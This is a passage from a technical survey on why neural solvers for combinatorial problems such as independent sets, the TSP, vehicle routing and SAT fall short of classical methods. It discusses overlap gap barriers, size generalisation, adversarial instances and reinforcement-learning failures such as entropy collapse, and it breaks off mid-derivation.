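Some networks provably fail on large random graphs, but the proof concerns independent sets. In a random graph with n vertices where each pair has an edge with probability d/n, the average degree is about d. For large d, the largest independent set has about 2(ln d/d)n vertices. A simple greedy algorithm finds a set about half that size, and no known polynomial-time algorithm improves on this by a fixed percentage as d grows. Gamarnik reports a conjecture that no such algorithm exists, but proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

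Gamarnik and Sudan (2013), in *Limits of local algorithms over sparse random graphs*, found an obstacle by counting pairs of independent sets. Suppose each set has x units and the two share y units. To leading order, the average number of such pairs in a random graph is

$$\exp\left[\frac{n \ln^2 d}{d}\left(2x - y - x^2 + \frac{y^2}{2}\right)\right]$$

The terms 2x − y come from the number of ways to choose the vertices, and the other two come from the probability that neither set contains an edge. The bracket is smallest at y = 1, where it equals 2x − x² − 1/2, which is negative when x is above 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.71 units. The average number of pairs then shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a typical large graph has no such pairs.

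As a fraction of the optimum, 1.71 units is 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85.4%. Any two independent sets larger than this must therefore share either clearly more than one unit or clearly less, which is called the overlap gap property.

The gap is a problem for local algorithms. A local algorithm gives every vertex a random number, then decides whether to include each vertex using only the graph and the numbers within r steps of it. A trained graph network with r layers and random starting vectors works this way.

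Suppose such a network reliably found independent sets of 1.8 units on random regular graphs. Almost every vertex in these graphs has the same surroundings, a tree in which each vertex has d neighbours, so the network's choices depend on the random numbers. If we run the network twice with unrelated numbers, the two sets overlap only by chance, and for large d the overlap is far below one unit.

Suppose we replace the first run's numbers with the second's, one vertex at a time, and run the network after each change. Each new number affects only decisions within r steps, so the overlap with the original set falls gradually from 1.8 units to almost nothing. At some point the overlap must be about one unit, while both sets still have about 1.8 units. The count showed that no such pair exists, so the network cannot find sets that large.

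This result disproved a conjecture by Hatami, Lovász and Szegedy that local algorithms could find nearly the largest independent sets. Gamarnik and Sudan suspected that the true limit was one half and that the extra 1/(2√2) came from their method. Rahman and Virág (2014) proved this in *Local algorithms for independent sets are half-optimal*. They did so by studying the overlaps among many independent sets instead of two, as *Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs* (2026) explains. Wein (2020) extended the limit of one half to algorithms based on low-degree polynomials in *Optimal Low-Degree Hardness of Maximum Independent Set*.

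Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, applied these results to the dispute over the physics-inspired network. If the number of layers stays fixed while the graph grows, a graph network finds at most half the optimum on random regular graphs of large degree, even with longer vectors or a better update rule. Since a simple greedy algorithm also reaches half the optimum, Gamarnik concluded that graph networks have very little room to outperform it.

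### Does the theorem explain the networks' losses?

The theorem applies to graphs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. In a graph where every vertex has 5 neighbours, a two-layer network's output at any vertex depends on at most 26 vertices. With ten layers, the corresponding tree would have 1.7 million vertices, so on a graph of a million vertices each output can depend on almost the whole graph. The theorem also does not apply when the number of iterations grows with the instance, as Skenderi and colleagues note about their own tests.

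The limits also apply only when the degree is large. At d = 5, the independent sets that Schuetz and colleagues reported for the physics-inspired network are at least 88% of the optimum size, above both one half and the older limit of 85.4%. Gamarnik acknowledges that proving an overlap gap at such small degrees is still an open problem.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch on random graphs with up to a million vertices, where ReduMIS consistently found independent sets larger than 1.2 units. On their graphs with 3,000 vertices and average degree 100, one unit is 138 vertices. Even DIFUSCO, the weakest solver there, found 171 vertices, so the supposed limit of one unit cannot explain the differences between the solvers. They note that a proof behind a related conjecture assumes an average degree above e^20, or about 485 million.

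It is also unclear whether the theorem covers the physics-inspired network that started the dispute. The proof applies only to rules fixed before the graph is drawn, since a rule chosen afterwards could contain the answer. Gamarnik treats the network as local because it has two layers. But according to Skenderi and colleagues, training on a graph also adjusts the starting vector of every vertex. Each training step can therefore carry information further, and after thousands of steps a vertex's vector may depend on distant parts of the graph.

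Maximum cut is the clearest sign that the networks have another problem. Gamarnik notes that researchers do not expect an overlap gap for this problem on ordinary random graphs. El Cheairi and Gamarnik (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Universality, Low-Degree Polynomials, and Max-Cut in Sparse Random Graphs* that local algorithms can get close to the optimum on sparse random graphs when the degree is large. Yet Boettcher's simple search beat the physics-inspired network on maximum cut as well.

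Deeper networks might still face a version of the barrier. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2026) examines a quantum algorithm that, like a graph network, works in layers. The barrier is known to hold for this algorithm on sparse graphs when the number of layers grows as the logarithm of the graph's size. How many layers it would take to get past the barrier is an open question. In simulations of one constraint problem, a superpolynomial function fitted the number of layers needed better than a polynomial did. Because these results concern a quantum algorithm and the simulations used small instances, they are weak evidence about trained networks.

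The argument can also work without locality. The overlap gap blocks any stable algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the instance changes slightly. A network with 2N iterations uses information from the whole graph, but it could still be stable. Researchers have recently extended the argument to some unstable algorithms, namely online ones, which must make each decision before receiving the rest of the input. Non-backtracking solvers can use the whole graph before each decision, so these results do not automatically apply to them.

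### When good weights exist but training misses them

If distance were the main problem, adding layers should help. George and Cantwell (2026) tested this in *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization*, using maximum cut on graphs with 8,192 vertices. Their baseline, which involves no training, starts with a random number at each vertex and repeatedly subtracts the average of the neighbours' numbers. This pushes neighbours towards opposite signs, and each vertex's final sign determines its side of the cut.

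Shallow networks did worse than this baseline. Networks with about 16 layers were roughly competitive with it, but much deeper ones did no better than random guessing. The baseline is almost exactly a very deep network with one number per vertex and fixed weights, so good weights for a deep network do exist. George and Cantwell therefore call the collapse "a failure of learning". When they started training from weights that reproduce the baseline, 256-layer networks did considerably better than the baseline.

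George and Cantwell found larger cuts by starting their neural network from a stronger classical method, min-sum. Min-sum passes messages along the edges to estimate how much worse the best solution would be if a vertex were on the other side. It is exact on trees but makes mistakes on graphs with cycles. Their network initially does the same calculation and then learns corrections. On random graphs of degree 3, it cut about 1.384n edges, compared with about 1.31n for plain min-sum and 1.337n for the improved physics-inspired network on graphs of this kind.

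Simulated annealing did about as well as this network in a similar running time, and better when George and Cantwell let the number of annealing steps grow as n log n. Annealing also did better on graphs with many short cycles, although the network closed about 80% of the gap between min-sum and annealing there. These comparisons did not count the computation used to train the network.

For satisfiability, *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2025) proposes a different obstacle to learning, called oversquashing. A network has to compress everything it receives from surrounding variables into a vector of fixed length, which loses information. In 4-SAT at α = 9, a variable appears in 36 clauses on average and shares them with 108 other variables, compared with only 24 other variables in 3-SAT at α = 4. One step further out in a large formula,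 these numbers of variables rise to more than 11,000 and about 600.

Skenderi measures bottlenecks in the graph by its curvature, which is negative at edges that join large neighbourhoods with few other connections between them. In random K-SAT, the curvature approaches 2/K − 2 as the clause-to-variable ratio α grows, so it is more negative for larger K. This could explain why networks fail on 4-SAT at values of α too low for the solutions to form clusters, since the bottlenecks exist with or without clustering.

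To test the idea, Skenderi removed some of the worst bottleneck edges from the test graphs and added less curved ones. Without retraining, NeuroSAT's accuracy on 4-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold rose from 44% to 69%. But each edge in these graphs places a literal in a clause, so changing the edges also changed the formulas. Skenderi describes the altered formulas as easier to solve, which may account for some of the improvement instead of better communication.

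A curvature-based measure also correlated with NeuroSAT's error much more strongly than clause density did (0.98 versus 0.32), but across only four datasets. Skenderi tried simple networks that take curvature into account, but they did not consistently improve results.

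## Why do trained solvers fail on larger or different graphs?

Trained solvers also fail on graphs that are not especially hard, because they differ from those in the training set. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The graphs may differ in size, density (how many neighbours a vertex has, or how close together cities are on a map) or structure, such as whether customers cluster in towns.

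Changing the size often changes the density too. Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026), in *From Comparison to Selection*, placed 20, 50 or 100 delivery customers at random in a unit square. The average distance between two customers was 0.52 at every size, but the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 0.124 with 20 customers to 0.052 with 100. They then trained an attention network on each size and tested it on the others. On 100 customers, the network trained on 20 produced routes 5.2% longer than the network trained on 100. On 20 customers, the network trained on 100 did 7.8% worse than the one trained on 20, even though small instances are easier. These percentages compare the networks with each other, not with the optimal routes.

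### The first transfer experiments

Researchers hoped that a network could learn on small instances and then solve large ones, because training on large ones took so much computation. In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020), a network trained for about 500 hours on 12.8 million maps of 200 cities still did worse than furthest insertion, a simple heuristic that repeatedly adds the city farthest from the current tour.

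Joshi and colleagues therefore trained identical networks on smaller maps and tested them on maps of up to 200 cities. The network trained on 20 cities did badly on large maps, and the one trained on 100 did badly on very small ones. Only the network trained on 100 cities beat the furthest insertion heuristic on 200-city maps. Training on a mixture of 20 to 50 cities gave good results within that range, but beyond it did no better than training on 50 cities alone. Earlier papers had mostly tested networks on the size they were trained on, so these failures did not show up.

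The training method also affects how well a solver transfers. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) found that reinforcement learning transferred better to larger maps than supervised training. The 2020 experiments gave the same result when the network took its top choice at each step, but supervised training did better when the program kept the 128 most probable partial tours.

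### Attention spreads out

An attention layer gives each city i a score s_i and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the right city has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. With 20 cities, a softmax gives the right one a weight of e^5/(e^5 + 19), or 0.89. With 100 cities it gets 0.60, with 1,000 it gets 0.13, and with 10,000 only 0.015. The weight falls because each extra city adds a term to the denominator, even though the scores stay the same.

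Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest of n scores differ by at most δ, no softmax weight can exceed e^δ/n. If δ stays fixed, every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights drifted towards equal shares as the sets grew.

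How soon this becomes a problem depends on δ. The attention network that Joshi and colleagues used keeps its final scores between −10 and 10, so δ can be as large as 20. With that difference between the right city and every other, the right city would still have 98% of the weight among 10 million cities. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a clear final choice on any map in current benchmarks. But a much smaller difference is enough on small maps, so training on them does little to increase it.

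One remedy is to multiply every score by log n / log n₀, where n₀ is the training size. For 100 cities and a network trained on 20, the factor is 1.54, which raises the weight in the example from 0.60 to 0.96. When Lassoued and colleagues applied this correction to networks trained on 20 customers and tested on 100, the gap fell only from 5.2% to 3.8%.

Some of the uncertainty must come from inputs unlike those in training, because flattening also cannot explain the losses on smaller instances. The weights should become sharper with fewer customers, yet on 20 customers the network trained on 100 was less decisive than the one trained on 20.

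### Depth, degree and averages

In a graph network, information travels one edge per layer, and the networks in the 2020 experiments had only three or four layers. If each city is joined to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, a map with four times as many cities takes about twice as many steps to cross, so information that could cross a training map may not cross a larger one. Joshi and colleagues instead joined each city to the nearest 20% of all cities, which keeps the number of steps roughly constant. Solvers using this rule transferred better to larger maps than solvers that joined every pair of cities, but solvers using a fixed number of neighbours did not.

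However, under the 20% rule, a city's number of neighbours grows with the map, from 10 on a map of 50 cities to 40 on a map of 200. If a network adds up the vectors of each city's neighbours, the sums on larger maps become several times larger than any in training. Networks that did this generalised worse than a network that ignored the neighbours. Taking the average or the maximum worked better, since neither grows with the number of neighbours. A similar problem arose with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages stored during training. The stored averages were wrong for larger maps, and the networks did better without normalisation. Recomputing the averages on the test maps fixed the problem.

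Averages have a drawback too, because they vary less between large instances than between small ones. At every step, Lassoued and colleagues' network summarises the whole instance by averaging all the customers' vectors. The variance of this average fell from about 0.0014 with 20 customers to between 0.0003 and 0.0004 with 100. A network trained on 100 customers has therefore seen only a narrow range of averages, and those of smaller instances lie far outside it. Using a learned, weighted average reduced the gap from 7.8% to 6.9% when going from 100 customers to 20, but made the transfer from 20 to 100 slightly worse.

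A smaller transfer gap does not always mean shorter routes. When Lassoued and colleagues replaced the attention layers that read the instance with simple averaging, the gap for going from 20 to 100 customers fell to 2.2%, but the routes were 1.2% longer than the original network's. The gap shrank because it was measured against an averaging network trained on 100 customers, which was also worse.

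### Structure and the Steiner tree test

A network can also learn features that are useful only for one kind of graph. *Generalization of Machine Learning for Problem Reduction* (2020) tested a model that shrinks a TSP instance before another solver solves it. The model's errors stayed small on new instances of the variant it was trained on, but grew as the test variants became less similar to that one.

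Training data can encourage such narrow learning. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) describes a theoretical result by Yehuda and colleagues. A program that quickly generates instances together with their correct answers can cover only an easier part of an NP-hard problem, and its instances may contain superficial clues to the answer. If the test set comes from the same program, a network that relies on these clues will still score well.

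Feng and colleagues looked for a different weakness, using the Steiner tree problem of finding the cheapest tree that connects a given set of vertices, called terminals. The tree may pass through other vertices, called Steiner points, and once these are known the rest is much easier. They trained one graph network to predict Steiner points on Euclidean graphs, where the vertices are points on a plane, and another on non-Euclidean graphs. The training answers came from the exact solver SCIP-Jack. The first network quickly became accurate, but the second made no progress. Distribution shift cannot be the cause, since each network trained on its own kind of graph. Feng and colleagues conclude that graph networks rely on local patterns and cannot really capture global structure.

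The test supports this for one unusual family of graphs. Their generator for non-Euclidean training data produces hypercubes, in which each vertex is a string of 0s and 1s and has an edge to every string that differs in one place. All vertices have the same number of neighbours, so a network can tell them apart only by the terminals and the slightly randomised edge costs. The hypercubes also had at most 1,024 vertices, whereas some Euclidean training graphs had 25,000. The second network may therefore have had fewer examples to learn from, as well as a harder task.

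Networks can learn something from other non-Euclidean data. Feng and colleagues also tested a network called RRNCO on the asymmetric TSP, in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The instances came from applications such as crane operation and robot motion planning. RRNCO's average gap was 1.4% on the easy set. On the hard set, which had 323 to 932 cities, its gap was 15.5%, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3.

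### Running out of memory and time

Some neural solvers fail on large graphs because they run out of memory, regardless of what they have learned. A standard transformer compares every pair of cities. With 10 million cities there are 100 trillion ordered pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 400 terabytes. Feng and colleagues saw neural solvers run out of memory on four of their eight problems. One was the minimum dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. The hard instances have between 1 million and 4.3 million vertices. DiffUCO and its successor, SDDS, ran out of memory on all of them, while Gurobi found solutions on a single processor core.

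Solvers that build a tour one city at a time, such as LEHD, can run out of time on large graphs, and each step takes longer when more cities remain. In a test of fast settings, LEHD took 6 seconds for 1,002 cities and 4,767 seconds for 18,512. The larger run averaged about a quarter of a second per city. Even if steps got no slower than that, the benchmark's largest TSP, with 10 million cities, would take about a month. LKH-3 took 5 seconds for the 18,512 cities and found a much shorter tour.

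### Designs for larger instances

Linear-complexity models reduce memory use and running time, because both grow only in proportion to the number of cities. SIL, one such model, took 27 seconds for the 1,002-city instance and 41 seconds for the 18,512-city one. Its gap rose from 0.8% to 5.6%, while LKH-3's rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. When Feng and colleagues gave SIL an hour per instance on the hard TSP set, its gap averaged 21%, compared with 77% for LEHD and 2.9% for LKH-3. On the hard vehicle-routing set, where LEHD solved nothing, SIL came within 11.4% of the best known solutions and hybrid genetic search within 6.7%.

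Another approach divides a large map into pieces of the size used in training. If the cities are spread evenly, enlarging each piece to fill the square also restores the usual spacing between them. Fu and colleagues merged a network's predictions for such pieces and then searched for a complete tour. Joshi and colleagues report that this worked for up to 1,000 cities. The network never has to handle an unfamiliar size, but the search has to join the pieces well.

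Other designs make attention more local. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain transformer with one whose attention scores also depend on each city's nearest neighbours. After training on 100-city maps, both networks attended mostly to nearby cities on maps of that size, but only the second still did so on 1,000-city maps.

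Besides using local attention, Davidovitch and colleagues train their solver, ResizeCO, first on solved small instances and then by reinforcement learning at the target size. They tested it on up to 10,000 cities or customers and report that it finds better routes than other learned solvers in the same running time, and better routes than classical solvers when time is very short. But ResizeCO also includes a new local search that runs on a GPU, so these results do not show how much the network contributes. Users also have to train again for each new size, which adds to the computation that the network's benefits have to justify.

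Training on several sizes has a mixed record. Lassoued and colleagues trained a network that learned to adjust its attention scores to the size, first on 20 customers and then on 50. On 100 customers its gap was 2.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network trained in the same way. But the ordinary network trained only on 50 customers had a gap of 0.55%, so training on 20 customers first seems not to have helped. This fits the 2020 result that mixing in smaller maps did not help with larger ones. Lassoued and colleagues eventually kept all their networks and chose between them according to the number of customers, which shortened routes by up to 3.2% compared with always using the original design.

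### Small changes that break a network

A test set may miss the instances on which a solver does worst, so Geisler and colleagues searched for them. This is difficult because the search requires the right answer to every new instance, so they changed instances in ways that leave the answer known. For example, if a formula has a known solution, they can add or remove any terms, and the solution still works as long as it makes at least one term in every clause true.

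They used this to attack the original version of NeuroSAT, which only predicts whether a formula has a solution. It was right about 89% of the time on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The attack used the network's gradients to find the most damaging changes. Changing 0.2% of the terms made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas, whereas random changes had almost no effect. Ordinary testing would therefore probably not have exposed the weakness.

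For the TSP, Geisler and colleagues added a new city Z between two neighbouring cities P and Q on an optimal tour. Going through Z adds a detour of

$$d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) - d(P,Q)$$

The new tour is optimal if inserting Z between P and Q adds less distance than inserting it between any other pair of cities. Removing Z from any tour of the enlarged map shortens it by at least that added distance and leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum. Every tour of the enlarged map is therefore at least as long as the new one.

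Adding five cities to 20-city maps did less damage, raising the gap of a network that predicts tours to just over 2%. This is still poor for such small maps, since furthest insertion has a gap of about 2.3% on ordinary ones.

Training on the altered formulas raised NeuroSAT's accuracy slightly, from 50% to 54% under attack and from 81.1% to 82.7% on ordinary formulas with 50 to 100 variables. Adding 10% more ordinary training data made almost no difference.

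### Do classical solvers have the same problem?

An exact solver that finishes will answer these altered formulas correctly, but other inputs can make it very slow. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, used general-purpose optimisation programs to search for such inputs. The programs repeatedly changed an instance, timed a solver on it, and used the result to choose the next change. The programs needed no information about how the solver worked.

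The search found a 20-city TSP instance that took Concorde 8 seconds to solve. The hardest of 100,000 random instances took 0.8 seconds, and a benchmark map of 229 cities took 2.2 seconds. For satisfiability, the search found a 200-variable formula that took each of three solvers at least 12 seconds, 26 times as long as the hardest random formula. When the search could also choose the number of clauses, its hardest formula had 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the point where random 3-SAT formulas stop having solutions.

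Many of these instances were hard only for the solvers under attack. A fourth satisfiability solver, which works differently, solved the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. Concorde makes some random choices, and one TSP instance that took 10 seconds with the seeds used in the search took only 1.3 seconds with new ones. Classical solvers thus also have weaknesses specific to each solver, but the result is usually a slower run or a missing proof. On one scheduling problem, for example, CP-SAT found a valid schedule but could not prove it optimal within ten minutes. Fravel and colleagues did not attack any neural solvers. Searching for instances that produce bad answers, rather than slow ones, would require knowing the optimum of every instance tried, which constructions like Geisler and colleagues' can supply.

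Classical heuristics can also give worse solutions on some kinds of input than on others. In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) compared classical and neural solvers on vehicle-routing problems with 100 customers arranged in different patterns. Each solver had 50 seconds per instance. Depending on the pattern, routes from LKH-3, a classical heuristic, were between 0.2% and 1.7% longer than those from hybrid genetic search. Routes from NeuOpt, a network that guides a local search, ranged from 2.0% shorter to 15.1% longer. The pattern therefore affected LKH-3 much less than NeuOpt, even though the networks had been trained on the same patterns they were tested on.

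Thyssens and colleagues also tested whether networks do better when the same customers keep reappearing, as they do for many delivery companies. They created fixed pools of 200 to 10,000 customers and drew training and test instances from the same pool. The benefit was uneven. On one pool of 200 customers, this training reduced one network's gap from 9.5% to 1.8% but raised NeuOpt's from 2.9% to 10.0%.

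On a partly clustered pool of 10,000 customers, three of the four networks beat hybrid genetic search, the best by 4.2%. This is the study's strongest result for neural solvers, but it is surprising because LKH-3 came within 0.2% of genetic search on the same instances. Both classical solvers would therefore have to be about 4% from the optimum on only 100 customers. Proven optima for a few of these instances would show whether the classical solvers were that far off.

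## What goes wrong when a solver is trained by reinforcement learning?

Many neural solvers use reinforcement learning because it needs no solved examples, only a program that can score a finished solution. But it is hard to tell from a single score which of the hundreds of decisions behind it were good. Training can also make a policy settle on the same choices too early, or damage the network so that it stops learning.

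### One score for many decisions

A state is the instance together with the partial solution so far, and an action is the next vertex or city. The policy π gives every allowed action a probability. The reward r arrives only when the solution is complete, and it is the number of vertices in an independent set or minus the length of a tour. REINFORCE, the usual training method, moves the network's weights θ in the direction

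$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,\tau) - b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\Big]$$

where x is the instance, τ is the sequence of actions a₁ to a_T that produced the solution, and s_{t−1} is the state before action a_t. The baseline b(x) is an estimate of the score to expect on that instance. If a solution beats the baseline, training makes its actions more likely, and otherwise less likely. POMO, a widely used training method for routing, takes the average score of many solutions to the same instance as its baseline.

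The difference r − b, called the advantage, multiplies the whole sum, so every decision in a solution gets the same credit or blame. Suppose an untrained policy picks evenly among the remaining vertices of the eight-vertex graph on which degree greedy fails. It starts with a, b or c in three runs out of eight and then always reaches the optimum of 3. All other runs end with 2, so the average score is 2.375. A run that picks v and then a clique member has an advantage of −0.375 relative to that average, so training lowers the probability of both picks, even though only the first lost the optimum. After v, all four clique members were equally good. Working out which decisions deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

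Averaging over many runs helps identify bad decisions, because a harmless decision appears in both good and bad solutions. For a graph with eight vertices, a few dozen runs may be enough. In a tour of 1,000 cities, the effect of one bad step is hard to separate from those of the other 999.

The training signal also gets weaker as the policy improves. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, found that most advantages of a trained policy were close to zero, because its solutions to any one instance were nearly equally good. The updates then become very small, and the policy can get stuck short of the optimum.

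### When the network stops telling states apart

Policy collapse can begin inside the network. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studies it in PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method that makes several updates from each batch of runs. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, PPO stops pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set percentage.

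The rank of the network's last hidden layer is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe 99% of the variation in its vectors. A low rank means the network represents different states in nearly the same way. Rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight set-ups with simulated robots. Performance collapsed in three of the games and in three of the four robot tasks, and it collapsed sooner when PPO made more updates per batch.

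PPO's limit should have prevented such drastic changes, but it applies to each state separately. If the vectors for two states are nearly parallel, an update for one also changes the action probabilities in the other and can push an action there past its limit. These larger changes damage the representation further, until most neurons in the last layer output zero. By then the network has also lost much of its ability to learn, so more training does not repair it. Penalising changes to the last layer's inputs prevented the collapse in two Atari games.

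All these experiments used games and control tasks, with fairly small networks that had no normalisation layers. The attention networks used for routing have such layers, and most train with versions of REINFORCE instead of PPO, so they may not lose rank in the same way.

### When every sample is the same

The collapsed Atari policies chose almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Entropy collapse is the opposite problem, in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic. The entropy of a policy in state s is

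$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely.

Training should reduce a policy's entropy somewhat, since a policy that always outputs the optimum has the highest expected reward. But if the policy settles on a merely decent solution, most runs repeat it, and better solutions are rarely sampled and reinforced. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute this to the objective, which penalises a policy for producing bad solutions but not for missing good ones. They trained language models on NP-hard problems and added a term that spreads probability over all sampled answers according to their rewards. Average answer quality, measured against heuristic solvers, rose from 40.1% to 43.9%.

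Low entropy also makes best-of-k sampling less useful, because drawing the same solution k times is no better than drawing it once. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues that drew 1,280 tours per map from a trained attention network. About 88% of the tours were duplicates on maps with 50 cities, leaving about 150 different tours, and 17% were duplicates on maps with 100 cities. Duplicates are harmless if the repeated tour is optimal, so these figures don't measure how much quality was lost.

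*Simulation-guided Beam Search for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) gives clearer evidence of harm, from a POMO policy for delivery routes with 100 customers. The routes that the policy built by always taking its top choice kept improving with more training. But the routes found by a three-hour search starting from the same policy got worse after about 200 hours of training. Adding an entropy bonus to the training objective prevented or at least reduced this decline. Sultana, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Vehicle Routing Problems using Policy Optimisation*, had already used such a bonus to stop policies from settling too quickly on poor routes.

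### Ways to keep solutions varied

POMO makes a policy produce varied tours by starting one from each city. An optimal tour passes through every city, so it can start at any of them. Jolly and Xavier (2026), in *Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tested this on 100-city maps. They ran a policy from all 100 starts on eight rotated or reflected copies of each map, and the best of these 800 tours had an average gap of about 0.02%. The best of 128 random tours from the same policy had a gap of 0.24%. The larger number of tours explains only part of this difference, because going from 64 random tours to 128 reduced the gap by just 0.06 percentage points, and each doubling helped less than the one before.

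Using multiple starts is less suitable when the first choice matters, as in finding independent sets. Even in delivery routing, where POMO tries many first customers, the policy never properly learns to choose one.

Another option is to train for the best of several samples. Jolly and Xavier compared a method that gives extra weight to the best tour in each batch with one that rewards tours for their chance of being the best of eight. The second method had a smaller best-of-8 gap (0.38% versus 0.63%) but a slightly larger single-sample gap (2.32% versus 2.24%). These are averages over only three training runs per method. *PolyNet* (2024) trains one network to follow K different strategies and updates it only on the best of the K solutions, so a strategy can specialise in some instances and do badly on others.

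Preference-based losses address the shrinking advantages. Pan and colleagues compare two solutions to the same instance and train the policy to make the better one more likely, using the probability

$$p(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_2 \mid x)]\big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α sets how sharply the policy should separate the two. A tour that is 0.1% shorter counts as much as one that is 10% shorter, so the signal does not fade as the tours improve. On 100-city maps this reduced POMO's gap from 0.15% to 0.07%, and on delivery routes with 100 customers from 1.76% to 1.37%. Entropy was also higher early in training.

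A preference loss that ignores how much better one solution is than another can lead to poor results on larger instances. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the orienteering problem, where the aim is to collect the most prize money on a route of limited length. After training on 100 stops, all their policies slightly outperformed the classical heuristic Compass at that size. On 500 stops, the policy trained with the plain preference loss fell 56% short of Compass, and POMO fell 20% short. A preference loss that gave more weight to larger differences reduced the shortfall to 8%. After further training at the larger sizes, this version collected 3% more than Compass with 500 stops and 5% more with 2,000. On a standard library with many clustered instances, however, even the best result from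 all its policies left a gap of 19% for 400 to 2,000 stops.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied the network's internal vectors were while it built a route. On 500 and 1,000 stops, the policy trained with the plain preference loss had high entropy but relatively uniform vectors. This resembles the collapse in the Atari games, but it appeared when the policy was tested on unfamiliar sizes, not during training. They stress that they found only a correlation between varied vectors and better results.

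GFlowNets aim to sample each solution in proportion to its reward, so they should keep producing a variety of good solutions. In practice they can still lose that variety. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a GFlowNet-style method for language models uses an objective that does not penalise the model for missing good solutions.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Even a well-trained policy has to be extremely reliable if it is non-backtracking. Suppose each step keeps the optimum reachable with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance of reaching the optimum is then

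$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%, \qquad 0.999^{10000} \approx 0.005\%$$

for 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Ten independent runs would raise the first figure to 99%, but even a thousand runs would raise the second only to about 4%. For a single run of 10,000 steps to have an even chance, the policy could afford only one such mistake in about 14,400 decisions.

Real decisions are not independent, and a decision that rules out the optimal tour may add very little length. *HyCO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the added length on 128 maps of 500 cities by letting POMO build the first part of a tour, then computing the best possible way to finish it. Any extra length compared with the optimal tour must come from POMO's decisions so far. This extra length grew almost in proportion to the number of cities visited, with a median exponent of 1.02, so later mistakes on these maps did not add much more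 length than earlier ones.

### Comparing a finished solution with greedy choices

To find where a solver's choices go wrong on independent sets, Wu and colleagues introduced serialisation, which turns a finished set into an order of choices. From the vertices in the set, a program takes the one with the fewest remaining neighbours, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until the set is used up. At each step it checks whether any vertex in the remaining graph had a smaller degree. If none did, degree greedy could have made the same choice. Ties can be broken in different ways, so the program tries 100 orders and keeps the one that agrees most with degree greedy.

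On the eight-vertex graph, the optimal set {a, b, c} starts with a vertex of degree 5, which greedy would not choose first because v has degree 3. Removing the degree-5 vertex and its neighbours leaves the other two vertices in the set with no edges, and greedy would take both. The best solution therefore departs from greedy only at the first choice.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on larger graphs. Solutions from ReduMIS, iSCO and LwD (the best learned solver in their tests) often differ from greedy in the first third of the order and agree with it much more in the rest. DIFUSCO's solutions agree with greedy less often throughout, and simple local search improves them more than it improves LwD's.

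The GFlowNet solver LTFT picks one vertex at a time, so the order of its choices is known. It picked a vertex of smallest degree in more than 85% of steps on most random graphs with an average degree of at least 30, and in more than 75% of steps on large, dense graphs with hubs. LTFT had thus largely learned a simple rule. Where it departed from that rule more often, it did worse than greedy, so departing from the rule does not necessarily improve results.

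The order is reconstructed for the other solvers, since ReduMIS adds and removes vertices many times before it finishes. LwD follows the successful pattern even though it does not backtrack, perhaps because it adds several vertices per step. If the important departures do come early, credit assignment is also hardest for them, because the most decisions lie between them and the final score.

### Handing over to a diffusion model

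HyCO tries to limit accumulated mistakes by letting the policy make only the first decisions. A diffusion model that has learned to complete partial solutions then fills in the rest. The theory behind it uses regret, the expected extra cost compared with the optimum. Let f(h) be the regret that the policy adds at step h, and g(h) the regret that the diffusion model adds. If HyCO switches after τ of d decisions, the total is

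$$L(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} f(h)\,dh + \int_{\tau}^{d} g(h)\,dh$$

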